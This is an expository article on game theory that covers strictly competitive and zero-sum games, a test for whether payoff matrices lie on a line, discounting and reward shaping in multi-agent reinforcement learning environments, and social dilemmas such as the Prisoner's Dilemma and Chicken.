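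For a symmetric game, the constant-sum test is sufficient. Both players' payoffs have the same minimum and maximum, so the scaling factor k must be 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric and its payoffs don't have a constant sum, so rescaling them cannot make it a zero-sum game.

### Why comparing single cells is not enough

Ann and Ben ranked their outcomes in opposite orders and still both preferred a coin toss to one of them. Players who randomize separately can have a common interest of the same kind. *Strictly Competitive Games*, a chapter of lecture notes by the computer scientist Krzysztof Apt, contains a game that shows how:

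| | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom row | 6, 0 | 2, 5 | 1, 6 |

The row player's payoffs, from its best cell to its worst, are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, and 1. The column player's payoffs in the same cells are 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, and 6. No cell is better than another for both players. The two payoffs add to 7 in every cell except (6, 0), where they add to 6.

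That one cell gives the players a common interest once they can randomize. Suppose the row player chooses the bottom row, and the column player chooses the first column with probability 0.38 and the third with probability 0.62. The row player averages 0.38 × 6 + 0.62 × 1 = 2.9, and the column player averages 0.38 × 0 + 0.62 × 6 = 3.72. Both would rather have the top left cell, where they get 3 and 4. The same is true for any probability between 1/3 and 0.4 for the first column. On the graph, the mixtures of (6, 0) and (1, 6) form the line segment between those points, which passes below (3, 4).

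The players have a common interest even when both play well. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses the top row with probability 5/6 and the column player chooses the first column with probability 0.4. The row player averages 3.6 and the column player about 3.33. They land on (6, 0) one time in fifteen, and their combined payoff there is one point lower than in any other cell. Both would gain if the row player agreed to always choose the top row and the column player agreed to choose the first column with probability 0.37, since they would then average 3.63 and 3.37. They would need a way to hold the column player to the agreement, though, because it could get 4 by always choosing the first column.

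Apt's chapter and Osborne and Rubinstein both define strict competitiveness in terms of individual cells of the payoff matrix, which works well as long as players never randomize. In that case only the order of each player's payoffs matters, and replacing (6, 0) with (6, 1) makes the game constant-sum without changing either player's ranking. Once players can randomize, the size of the gaps between payoffs also matters, and the change from 0 to 1 affects which risks the column player is willing to take.

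### The theorem on strictly competitive games

A game that passes the straight-line test is strictly competitive, because it is a zero-sum game with one player's payoffs rescaled. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) proved the less obvious converse, that every strictly competitive game passes the test. If the outcomes don't fall on a line, the players can't be opposed under every mixture.

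They write the column player's payoffs as −B, so their B is a table of the column player's losses. That table is called C here, because B already stands for the column player's payoffs, so C = −B. In a strictly competitive game, whenever the players move from one pair of mixed strategies to another, the row player's average payoff and the column player's average loss both rise, both fall or both stay the same. The theorem is that C must then equal λA + μ in every cell, for some positive λ and some μ. So B = −λA − μ, which is the straight-line test with k = λ and m = −μ.

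The proof first shows that A and C have their largest entries in the same cells. Suppose A has its largest entry in a cell where C does not. Moving from that cell to one where C is largest raises the column player's loss but cannot raise the row player's payoff, which is already at its maximum. This contradicts strict competitiveness. The same argument shows that the smallest entries of A and C are in the same cells. If all entries of A are equal, so are all entries of C, and the proof is complete.

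Otherwise, we rescale each table so that its entries run from 0 to 1. We subtract the table's smallest entry from every entry, then divide by its range, which is the largest entry minus the smallest. We call the rescaled tables A′ and C′. Rescaling doesn't change either player's preferences, and A′ and C′ have their ones in the same cells and their zeros in the same cells. We still have to show that they agree everywhere else.

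Apt's game passes the check on extreme cells, so it is a good place to see what happens when the tables disagree. Its entries, with A′ first and C′ second, are:

| | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.67 |
| Bottom row | 1, 1 | 0.20, 0.17 | 0, 0 |

We first find the cell where A′ and C′ differ most, which here is the top right cell, with a difference of about 0.13. We then construct a mixture that is worth exactly as much to the row player as this cell. To do so, we take one cell where A′ is 1 and one where it is 0. If they are in the same row, the row player plays that row and the column player mixes between the two columns, with probability p on the column of the cell where A′ is 1. If they are in the same column, the players' roles are reversed. If they share neither a row nor a column, both players mix, each putting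 probability p on their strategy from the cell where A′ is 1. As p goes from 0 to 1, the average of A′ goes continuously from 0 to 1, so for some p it equals the A′ entry in the cell we started with. In Apt's game, this happens at p = 0.8, where the bottom row gives the row player an expected payoff of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5, the same as the top right cell.

The row player is now indifferent between the mixture and the chosen cell. In a strictly competitive game the column player would be indifferent too, so the average of C′ over the mixture would equal the entry of C′ in that cell. Subtracting the equalities, the average difference between C′ and A′ over the mixture would equal the difference in the chosen cell. But that difference is the largest in the table, and the mixture gives some weight to a cell where the difference is zero, so the average must be smaller. The tables of a strictly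 competitive game therefore cannot differ in any cell, and A′ = C′. Undoing the two rescalings gives C = λA + μ, where λ is the range of C divided by the range of A.

In Apt's game the column player prefers the top right cell, which gives it 2, to the mixture, which gives it 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The top right cell is also no worse for the row player. Lowering p to 0.79 makes that cell better than the mixture for both players.

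Adler and colleagues also give an algebraic proof. They treat the payoff comparisons as polynomials and show that one must be a positive multiple of the other.

### A result that people used before anyone had proved it

*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) traces the idea that strictly competitive games are equivalent to zero-sum games to *Games and Decisions*, a 1957 textbook. Its writers, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, used the idea to justify studying only zero-sum games when they discussed strictly competitive ones. In a survey of game theory thirty years later, Aumann wrote that a game is strictly competitive if and only if the payoffs add to zero in each cell "for an appropriate choice of utility functions". He gave no proof and did not explain what "appropriate" meant. Adler and colleagues looked for a proof elsewhere but found only restatements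 of the claim. In some places they found strictly competitive games described as a wider class than zero-sum games.

Part of the confusion comes from a similar result that is easier to prove. If the players disagree about every possible lottery over outcomes, their payoffs lie on a line with negative slope. But players who randomize separately cannot produce every lottery. In Apt's game, they cannot randomize between the top left and bottom right cells without sometimes landing in the bottom left or top right. Aumann's statement assumes opposition only over the lotteries that separate randomization can produce, a weaker assumption that makes the proof harder.

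The 2009 proof covers games with finitely many actions. In 2023, Roberto Raimondo extended the result to games with continuous payoffs in which each player picks a number from an interval, such as a price or a steering angle. Khan and colleagues removed most of the remaining restrictions. Their version applies whenever each player can mix any two of its strategies and the mixture's expected payoff is the corresponding average of the two strategies' payoffs.

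One of their two proofs uses little beyond the finite theorem. It starts with the line through two outcomes between which the row player is not indifferent. The strategies behind these two outcomes and any third outcome form a small game with at most three actions for each player. By the finite theorem, the outcomes of that game lie on one falling line. Two points determine a line, so the third outcome lies on the line through the first two. The third outcome was arbitrary, so every outcome lies on this line.

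### Testing a matrix

By the theorem, a two-player game is strictly competitive exactly when it passes the straight-line test. In a game that fails, switching from some outcome or mixture of outcomes to another helps one player without hurting the other. The following procedure works on any two-player matrix.

1. Write out A and B as gains, with the same pair of actions in the same position. If a source gives the column player's losses, reverse their signs. If it gives one table for a symmetric game, use the transpose as B.
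2. Find the largest and smallest entries of each table. If every entry of A is the same and so is every entry of B, neither player cares what happens. If this is true of only one table, the game fails, because one player can gain at no cost to the other.
3. Divide the range of B by the range of A. The result is k, the only value that could work.
4. Calculate B + kA in every cell. If it is the same number everywhere, the game is strictly competitive, and that number is m. If k is also 1, the game is constant-sum, and if m is 0 as well, it is zero-sum.
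5. If the numbers differ, subtract the smallest from the largest. Call the result the spread.

| Game | k | B + kA | Spread | Spread as a share of B's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1 | 0 in every cell | 0 | 0% |
| Rescaled matching pennies | 0.01 | 1 in every cell | 0 | 0% |
| Apt's game | 1.2 | 7.2 to 8 | 0.8 | 13% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 2 to 6 | 4 | 80% |

The test takes little computation, even for very large games. *General Matching Games* (2025) uses the same four extreme entries to turn strictly competitive games into zero-sum ones, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of cells. In *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, Heyman and Gupta (2019) wrote a program that can identify strictly competitive games, though they designed it for the wider class of games that have the same equilibria as some zero-sum game. On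 a desktop computer, the program took an average of 3.6 seconds to process games with 10,000 actions for each player.

### Near-misses

Payoffs that come from measurement, such as the average scores of trained agents, will almost never lie exactly on a line. The spread shows how much a departure could matter. Whatever strategies the players use, the average of B + kA lies between its smallest and largest entries. A move from one pair of strategies to another therefore cannot raise it by more than the spread:

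k × (row player's gain) + (column player's gain) ≤ spread

This spread limits how much the two players could gain together, measured in the column player's units. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the limit is 4, which the players reach by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation and gaining 2 each. In a game with a spread of 0.01 and payoffs between −10 and 10, the players may be able to gain something by cooperating, but it would be very small compared with the payoffs.

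A sensible tolerance is the larger of the joint gain you are willing to ignore and the spread that measurement error alone could produce. Suppose every entry in both tables of a zero-sum game could be wrong by up to 0.1. The sums A + B can then be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, so a spread of up to 0.4 is not evidence of a common interest. If both tables use the same units, setting k to 1 is safer than calculating it from noisy extremes. If the units differ, fitting a line through all the cells will usually give a steadier estimate of k.

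Correlation is a rougher measure. *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games* draws payoffs from a random distribution, with a correlation between the two players' payoffs that ranges from −1 for zero-sum games to +1 for games with identical payoffs. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) describes a similar quantity as the level of "zero-sumness". The same statistic can be calculated over the cells of a single matrix, and it is exactly −1 when the outcomes lie on a downward-sloping line in a plot of one player's payoffs against the other's. Values above −1 are easy to misread. The correlation is about −0.99 in Apt's game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is about −0.69, which looks like strong opposition even though both players could gain by cooperating. Correlation also gives every cell equal weight, so a single outcome that is disastrous for both players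 can barely affect the correlation in a large matrix.

Deciding how to play requires a different kind of tolerance from deciding whether both players could gain. In *Beyond Strict Competition*, Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023) measure the distance between two games as the largest difference between what any player would gain from the same change to its own strategy in each. If the distance is δ and the players use an equilibrium of one game in the other, no player can gain more than δ by changing its strategy alone.

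Apt's game is at distance 1 from the constant-sum game with (6, 1) in place of (6, 0). In the equilibrium of that game, the row player chooses the top row with probability 0.8, and the column player mixes its first two columns as before. If the players use these strategies in Apt's game, the row player cannot gain by switching and the column player can gain only 0.08, far less than the guaranteed limit of 1. This distance cannot replace the spread, because it ignores any part of a player's payoff that depends only on the other player's choice. Two games can be at distance zero, with the same incentives throughout, even if one is zero-sum and the other has outcomes that both players prefer to others.

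Learning can also behave differently in a game that is only a small distance from zero-sum. Hussain and colleagues cite earlier work in which learning algorithms behaved chaotically after even slight departures from a zero-sum game. For a smooth version of Q-learning, they proved that the agents' strategies end up within a region around the equilibrium of a nearby zero-sum game. With two agents, the size of the region is at most 2δ/T, where T is the lower of the agents' exploration rates, which control how often they try actions that look inferior. Doubling T halves this limit. But this equilibrium takes exploration into account, and as T grows it moves towards choosing every action equally often. The agents therefore become more predictable partly because their payoffs influence their choices less.

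## Is an environment zero-sum when rewards arrive step by step?

An agent in a Markov game collects a reward at every step and tries to maximize its return. Two agents are therefore totally opposed only if their returns are opposed. This is the case whenever their rewards sum to zero at every step and both agents discount later rewards at the same rate.

### Rewards that cancel at every step

Let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the first agent's rewards in a two-player zero-sum Markov game, so that the second agent's are −x₀, −x₁, −x₂. With a common discount factor γ, the returns are:

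G₁ = x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …

G₂ = −x₀ − γx₁ − γ²x₂ − … = −G₁

If an episode can go on forever, the discount factor γ has to be below 1 and the rewards bounded, or the sums of discounted rewards may not be finite. The zero-sum property holds for every possible course of play, so it also holds on average, whatever policies the agents follow. Hidden information makes no difference, because it affects which actions the agents choose but not how the rewards add up.

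The environment is then one very large matrix game in which each action is a complete policy and each payoff is an expected return. This game is zero-sum, so the earlier results about messages, threats and Pareto-optimal outcomes apply to it. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) shows how to solve a game with a fixed number of steps by working backwards. With one step left, the agents face an ordinary matrix game in each state. With two steps left, each matrix entry is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the game that follows. Repeating this calculation back to the first step solves the full game. In the discounted version, each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state.

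The symmetry also reduces how much an algorithm has to store. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm for two-player, turn-based games that stores a single value for each state, since the other player's value is the same number with its sign reversed.

If the agents discount future rewards, an environment whose rewards cancel only by the end of the episode is not necessarily zero-sum. For example, if the first agent gains a point at step 3 and the second loses a point at step 5, the final scores add to zero, but with γ = 0.9 the gain is worth 0.73 and the loss only 0.59. If the second agent could delay its loss further, it would increase its own discounted return without reducing the first agent's.

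### Unequal discounting

Now suppose the rewards cancel at every step but the agents discount differently. The first agent has a discount factor of 0.99 and the second 0.9. The first gives up a point to the second now and gets two points back ten steps later, so the rewards are (−1, +1) and then (+2, −2). The returns are:

- first agent: −1 + 2 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ +0.81,
- second agent: 1 − 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ +0.30.

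Both agents are better off than if they had exchanged nothing. The exchange is a loan from a patient lender to an impatient borrower. If both had a discount factor of 0.99, the second agent's return would be −0.81 and it would refuse the exchange.

Unequal discounting can make a game non-zero-sum even if the only reward comes at the end. Take a game that pays +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Suppose the patient agent wins at step 50 in 70% of episodes and the impatient agent wins at step 10 in the other 30%. Their average discounted returns are about +0.15 and +0.10, so both prefer this to a certain draw. Both returns can be positive because the impatient agent discounts a loss at step 50 to almost nothing.

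Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that players with different discount factors can both gain by trading payoffs across time. They also found that many such trades cannot be part of an equilibrium, however patient the players are. In the loan, the borrower gains nothing by repaying. Carmona and Carvalho (2016), in *Repeated two-person zero-sum games with unequal discounting and private monitoring*, proved that when two players repeat a zero-sum matrix game, each player's equilibrium payoff is what it could guarantee in a single round, even if their discount factors differ and change over time.

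A short calculation shows why, for fixed discount factors γ₁ > γ₂ and a matrix game with value zero. Let Y₀, Y₁, Y₂ and so on be the second agent's expected return from each step onwards. In equilibrium none of these is negative, because the second agent could always switch to its optimal strategy and average zero from then on. The first agent's return works out as:

G₁ = −Y₀ − (γ₁ − γ₂)(Y₁ + γ₁Y₂ + γ₁²Y₃ + …)

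No term on the right can be positive, so G₁ is at most zero. The first agent can also guarantee itself zero, so G₁ is exactly zero, and then Y₀ must be zero too. The borrower therefore has no incentive to repay, even with the prospect of further loans.

The result depends on the players repeating the same matrix game with the same information. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (1999) gives examples of "cooperative" equilibria, with payoffs that do not add to zero, when one player knows more than the other. In a Markov game, the environment can also ensure that a player who gives up reward now gets it back later. For example, if a player gives up a piece for a position that is certain to win two pieces later, the opponent who took the first piece cannot prevent the loss.

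Unequal discounting does not always change how agents should play. *A stochastic game framework for patrolling a border* (2022) analyses a game between a patroller and smugglers in which the equilibria are the same as if every player had the patroller's discount factor. But a designer who wants the agents' interests to be completely opposed can give both agents the same discount factor.

### Episode length

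If the rewards at each step add to a constant c instead of zero, the two returns over an episode of T steps add to:

c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

If T is fixed, this is a constant and the agents are still totally opposed. If T depends on what they do, both have an interest in prolonging the episode when c is positive and in ending it when c is negative.

In hisss, a software library for the game BattleSnake, changing one setting can stop a two-player game from being zero-sum. In the standard mode, a snake that dies gets −1 and the last survivor gets +1. Users can also add a reward for each turn survived, which is zero by default. If two snakes play with this reward set to 0.02, the default in the library's cooperative mode, a snake that loses after more than 100 turns collects more than a snake that wins on the first turn. Both snakes can therefore gain by avoiding each other to prolong the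 game.

A time penalty on both agents makes the game no longer zero-sum, because both gain from ending it sooner. If each loses 0.01 per step, an agent that is certain to lose gets a higher total reward by losing quickly, and so does the winner by winning quickly.

In *Pong* from PettingZoo, a widely used collection of multi-agent environments, a player who scores gets +1 and the opponent gets −1. But a player who does not serve within two seconds gets −1 with no change to the opponent's reward, and the timer starts again. This penalty stops a player from stalling forever, but it means that Pong is "no longer a purely zero sum game", according to the documentation. If each player stalls once, both lose a point. Their shared interest in avoiding penalties is slight, though, because each can avoid its own without the other's help. Two competent agents will rarely incur penalties, but the returns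 of two untrained agents may add up to well below zero.

### Rewards added for training

Agents learn slowly when the only reward is for winning, so designers often add smaller rewards for useful steps, a practice called reward shaping. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), an environment for real-time strategy games, gives +10 for winning and −10 for losing, but also +1 for each resource harvested, +1 for each valid attack and +4 for each combat unit produced. Two agents that harvest 20 resources each and then draw get 20 points each, twice the reward for winning. The underlying contest is zero-sum, and the researchers reported results on a separate score of +1, 0 or −1, but the agents learned from rewards that gave them a common interest in building up their economies.

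OpenAI avoided this when it trained a team of agents to play the video game Dota 2, by subtracting the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). If the five heroes on one team earn a points in total and the five on the other earn b, the teams end up with a − b and b − a, which sum to zero. The same correction for two agents in Gym-μRTS would make each harvested resource worth +1 to the agent that harvested it and −1 to its opponent. The game would be zero-sum again, but the rewards would still combine resources and victory, so an agent might give up a win for a large enough lead in resources.

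Shaping needs no correction if the designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the agent's reward at every step. In the discounted sum, each later potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so only the starting state's potential remains, provided that the potential is zero at the end of the episode. The shaping therefore adds the same amount to the agent's return whatever the agent does. OpenAI's designers modelled their rewards loosely on this method, but its guarantees did not apply to those rewards.

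Curiosity rewards can remove the conflict between players. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes agents that are rewarded for reaching situations they predicted badly. In one experiment, both paddles in Pong were trained on this reward alone, without using the score. The rallies grew longer until they broke the program running the game. Each paddle had its own set of outputs, but both shared the first layers of one neural network, so the experiment is weak evidence that two separate agents would learn to cooperate. It does show that conflict between the players depends largely on their rewards rather than on the rules of Pong.

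### Labels and definitions

Checking the rewards is more reliable than trusting a library's zero-sum label. In OpenSpiel, `get_type()` returns what the developer declared when registering the game, so the label stays the same if a user adds a bonus in the training code. Lanctot and colleagues define a zero-sum game by its final payoffs, without discounting, and let agents discount as they like. Most of the library's games give rewards only at the end, so the label remains accurate for two agents as long as both discount equally.

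*VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tests models that work with images and text in ten multi-agent games. It classifies the games by their rewards at each step. A game is cooperative if all agents always get the same reward, and competitive if the rewards add to zero for every state and joint action. All agents share one discount factor, so the two players' returns in a two-player competitive game are always opposed.

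Their definition of mixed-motive is less reliable. In words, it covers any game whose rewards are neither identical nor zero-sum, including one in which the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, even though the players' interests are completely opposed. The accompanying formula requires a single state and joint action in which the rewards differ and don't add to zero. Suppose a game pays (1, 1) at some steps and (1, −1) at all others. Its rewards are not always identical and not always zero-sum, but no single step meets both conditions, so the game fits none of the three categories. Applying the algebraic tests for a payoff matrix to returns avoids both problems.

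One of the benchmark's competitive games also seems to fall outside its own definition. A charger tries to reach a target and a blocker tries to keep it away. The charger's reward rises as it gets closer. The blocker's reward is the charger's distance from the target minus its own. If the charger's reward is simply minus its distance, the total is minus the blocker's distance, which changes as the blocker moves:

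| Charger's distance | Blocker's distance | Charger's reward | Blocker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

Both players prefer the second row. This shared preference has little effect on the benchmark's scores, because the models play only the blocker, against a simple program that always heads for the target. It would matter if two learning agents played each other.

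### Estimating a payoff matrix from trained agents

The full payoff matrix of an environment has a row or column for every policy, so it is far too large to write down. Researchers can instead estimate a small matrix from policies they have trained. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) did this for two games played on a grid in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*.

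In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each, and the apples grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam. An agent hit twice is out of the game for a set time, but neither agent gets a reward for the hit itself, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that radius.

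Each agent learned with its own neural network and treated the other as part of the environment. After 40 million training steps, agents in Gathering fired more often when apples were scarcer or a hit removed the opponent for longer. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more when the group reward and the capture radius were larger.

To estimate a matrix for Gathering, the researchers:

1. took policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors,
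2. drew a policy for each player and let the two play one episode,
3. entered the two returns in the cell for that pairing (two cooperators, two defectors, or one of each),
4. repeated this until the cell averages settled.

They did this for a range of apple growth rates and removal times, and most of the social dilemmas that resulted were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The estimated matrices show that Gathering is not constant-sum, since two peaceful agents each do better than two aggressive ones, who spend part of the episode removed from the game. Without discounting, it would be constant-sum if the agents always collected the same total number of apples. Wolfpack also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, as well as games of Chicken and Stag Hunt, in which a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

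The agents' settings also affected their behavior. In both games, agents with a higher discount factor were more likely to defect. In Gathering this is probably because firing brings a benefit only later, when the opponent is gone. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explained that aiming at a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Learning agents can therefore behave differently in two environments with the same kind of payoff matrix.

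*SocialJax* (2025) uses a version of the method for larger groups, comparing the average payoffs of cooperating and defecting policies as the number of cooperators changes.

An estimated matrix covers only the policies that someone trained, so even if it passes the test for strict competitiveness, an untrained policy might still benefit both players. A clear failure is more informative because it identifies actual policies that leave both players better off.

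### Sampling error

Returns vary from episode to episode, so every cell of an estimated matrix contains error. If an agent's return has a standard deviation of 5 apples, its average over 100 episodes will typically be off by about 0.5, and halving this error takes 400 episodes. The difference between two such averages is typically off by about 0.7, so a measured advantage of 0.3 apples for defecting would not show that defecting yields more apples. Leibo and colleagues gave no margins of error for their cells, and their classification is least certain for matrices near the boundary between two types of game.

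Error also makes the players' interests look less opposed than they are. The spread of B + kA depends on its highest and lowest cells, where errors are likely to be most extreme. In a constant-sum game with independent, normally distributed errors, the measured spread averages about two standard errors for a two-by-two matrix and about five for a ten-by-ten matrix.

You can avoid sampling error in the zero-sum test by adding the agents' returns within each episode instead of estimating the two tables separately. If the agents' rewards cancel at every step and they discount equally, the total is zero in every episode, however much the individual returns vary. A single episode with a different total (beyond rounding) shows that at least one of these conditions fails.

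Running more episodes cannot correct for a narrow choice of policies. Two training runs with the same settings can produce quite different agents, so a reliable estimate also requires several independently trained policies of each type.

### What the agent is actually pursuing

All these tests examine an environment's rewards, so they can't show that two agents are opposed unless the agents pursue those rewards. Reinforcement learning favours policies that earned high returns in training, but a policy may keep producing the same behaviour when conditions change. Leibo and colleagues relied on this persistence when they tested aggressive policies, trained with scarce apples, in other settings. Such a policy may keep firing at its opponent even where apples are so plentiful that firing gains it nothing.

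The gap can be wider for a language model that plays from written instructions. Unless someone trains it on the game, the points are just part of the text it reads. It may try to maximize them, or it may follow other tendencies from its training, such as helping the other player.

Poor play alone does not reveal whether a model is trying to win. Xu and colleagues describe models playing Breakthrough, a simplified relative of chess, that kept advancing their own front piece when the opponent was about to win. A model that isn't trying to win might play like this, but so might one that is trying to and misses the threat. In another game, a model predicted another player's move by considering what would maximize that player's score. This shows that the model could reason about the stated points, but one prediction about another player is little evidence of the model's own aims.

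Moves that are bad against every possible opponent are better evidence. Kuhn poker, another game in the benchmark, has three cards, and the king is the highest. A player who holds the king and faces a bet wins two chips by matching it and loses one by passing, so passing is a mistake whatever the player believes about the opponent. If a model passes anyway, but correctly answers separate questions about its card and the rules, it is probably optimizing for something other than chips.

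Some differences between stated and actual goals have no effect in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose an agent values its own points, r₁, fully and its opponent's at a fraction w. The opponent's points are −r₁, so the agent's payoff is r₁ + w(−r₁) = (1 − w)r₁. For any w between 0 and 1, this is a scaled-down version of the selfish payoff, so the agent has the same preferences as a selfish one. Goals that depend on something other than the points can change the game. For example, if both agents want to finish quickly, they share an interest that the stated rewards don't include.

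## What separates mixed-motive games and social dilemmas from zero-sum games?

Holmes and Moriarty play a mixed-motive game when both need to meet but prefer different stations. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which both players would be better off if both cooperated, but each has a reason not to. Two players in a zero-sum game never face this problem because cooperation can't make both better off.

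### Greed and fear

The simplest social dilemmas are symmetric games in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Four numbers describe such a game:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R, R | S, T |
| Defect | T, S | P, P |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. T is the temptation, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the "sucker's payoff" that the cooperator then gets. Hughes and colleagues use a standard definition of a social dilemma with three conditions:

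1. R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S, so a cooperator wants the other player to cooperate too.
3. T > R or P > S (or both), so each player has a reason to defect.

When T > R (greed), a player who is sure that the other will cooperate does better by defecting. When P > S (fear), a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. If fear is the only problem, two players who trust each other have no reason to defect. Trust does not remove greed, because a greedy player can exploit a trusting partner.

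Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma strict if it also satisfies 2R > T + S, which means that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. They treat this condition as optional because learning agents also have difficulty in dilemmas that don't meet it.

No symmetric two-player constant-sum game can be a social dilemma, because a social dilemma requires that mutual cooperation give each player a higher payoff (R) than mutual defection does (P). If the two payoffs add to c in every outcome, each player receives c/2 in both cases, so R = P. Rescaling one player's payoffs cannot produce an exception, because a symmetric game that is strictly competitive is always constant-sum.

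Only the first condition has to fail in a constant-sum game. If R > S, then S is below c/2, and T, which is c − S, is above it. So T > R and P > S, which means the players have both greed and fear. A constant-sum game can therefore give players the same reasons to defect as a social dilemma, but defecting does not reduce their combined payoff.

Dropping symmetry changes little. Every outcome of a two-player zero-sum game is Pareto-optimal, so both players cannot prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, whatever the designer calls the actions. (With three or more players, two of them can face a social dilemma inside a larger zero-sum game.)

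### Three dilemmas in Melting Pot

Melting Pot has environments based on three well-known social dilemmas. The payoffs below for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken come from the suite, and those for the Stag Hunt are typical values.

| | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | 2R and T + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | yes | yes | 6 > 5 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | yes | no | 6 < 7 |
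| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | no | yes | 8 > 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. With these payoffs, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other hunter also hunts stag more than half the time.

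In Chicken, cooperating means swerving ("dove") and defecting means driving on ("hawk"). Each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Melting Pot's version is not a strict dilemma, because two players who take turns playing hawk while the other plays dove average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they get if both always play dove. In Aumann's version, where R is 6, S is 2 and T is 7, both players do better by always playing dove than by taking turns.

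Agapiou and colleagues test agents in Chicken with partners that reward this kind of understanding. One partner plays hawk until the agent punishes it, then switches to tit-for-tat, copying the agent's previous choice. An agent that keeps giving way to this partner gets about 2 per encounter. If the agent plays hawk too, both get about 0 in that encounter, which is 2 less for the agent and 5 less for the partner than if the agent had given way. But the two can then take turns playing hawk and average 3.5 each. Like threats of shared damage, punishments that lower both players' payoffs are impossible in a two-player zero-sum game.

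As in Running With Scissors, agents collect items on the map and their inventories determine their mixed strategies, so they can cooperate to varying degrees. Suppose that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent picks up five items of one kind before an encounter, so that its inventory holds six of that kind and one of the other. Two agents that collected "cooperate" get about 2.8 each, and two that collected "defect" get about 1.4 each. If one agent collected "cooperate" and the other "defect", the cooperator gets about 0.6 and the defector about 4.2. The gaps between these payoffs are narrower than in the matrix, but all the conditions for a strict dilemma still hold.

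Some mixed-motive games are not social dilemmas. In Melting Pot's Bach or Stravinsky environment, which uses the payoffs of Holmes and Moriarty's mixed-motive game, the players disagree only about which of two good outcomes to reach, and neither choice counts as defecting. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the game creates a tension between the group's total reward and fairness among its members.

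### Splitting a game in two

You can write any two-player game as the sum of a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. If A is the row player's table and B the column player's, then:

- the common-interest part pays (A + B)/2 to both players,
- the zero-sum part pays (A − B)/2 to the row player and the negative of this to the column player.

Adding the two parts gives A for the row player, and subtracting the second from the first gives B for the column player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player's payoffs split like this, with the common-interest part first:

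| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 0 | 2.5 − 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5 + 2.5 | 1 + 0 |

In the common-interest part, defecting instead of cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 (from 3 to 2.5) if the other player cooperates and by 1.5 (from 2.5 to 1) if the other player defects. In the zero-sum part, defecting raises the player's payoff by 2.5 in either case. The gain is always larger than the loss, so both players defect. Each then gets 1 from the common-interest part, instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated, and nothing from the zero-sum part, because their gains cancel.

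### The coco value

In 2009, Kalai and Kalai used this split to propose how much each player should receive if the two could make a binding agreement. The result is called the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive". Rong and Halpern (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, define it from two numbers. The first, a, is the largest payoff in the common-interest part. The second, z, is the value of the zero-sum part. The coco value is then

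(a + z, a − z).

The players choose the outcome with the highest total payoff, and z measures how much stronger the row player's position is.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, a is 3. The zero-sum part is symmetric, so its value z is 0, and the coco value is (3, 3), which the players reach by both cooperating. In a zero-sum game, a is 0 and z is the value of the game, so the coco value is what each player can guarantee alone.

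In other games, the players need a side payment to reach the coco value. In Apt's nearly constant-sum game, the common-interest part is 3.5 in every cell except one, where it is 3. The value of the zero-sum part is about 0.14, so the coco value is about (3.64, 3.36). The players can reach it by choosing the top left cell, which pays 3 and 4, and having the column player give the row player 0.64. Each gains only about 0.03 over the equilibrium, because they have so little common interest.

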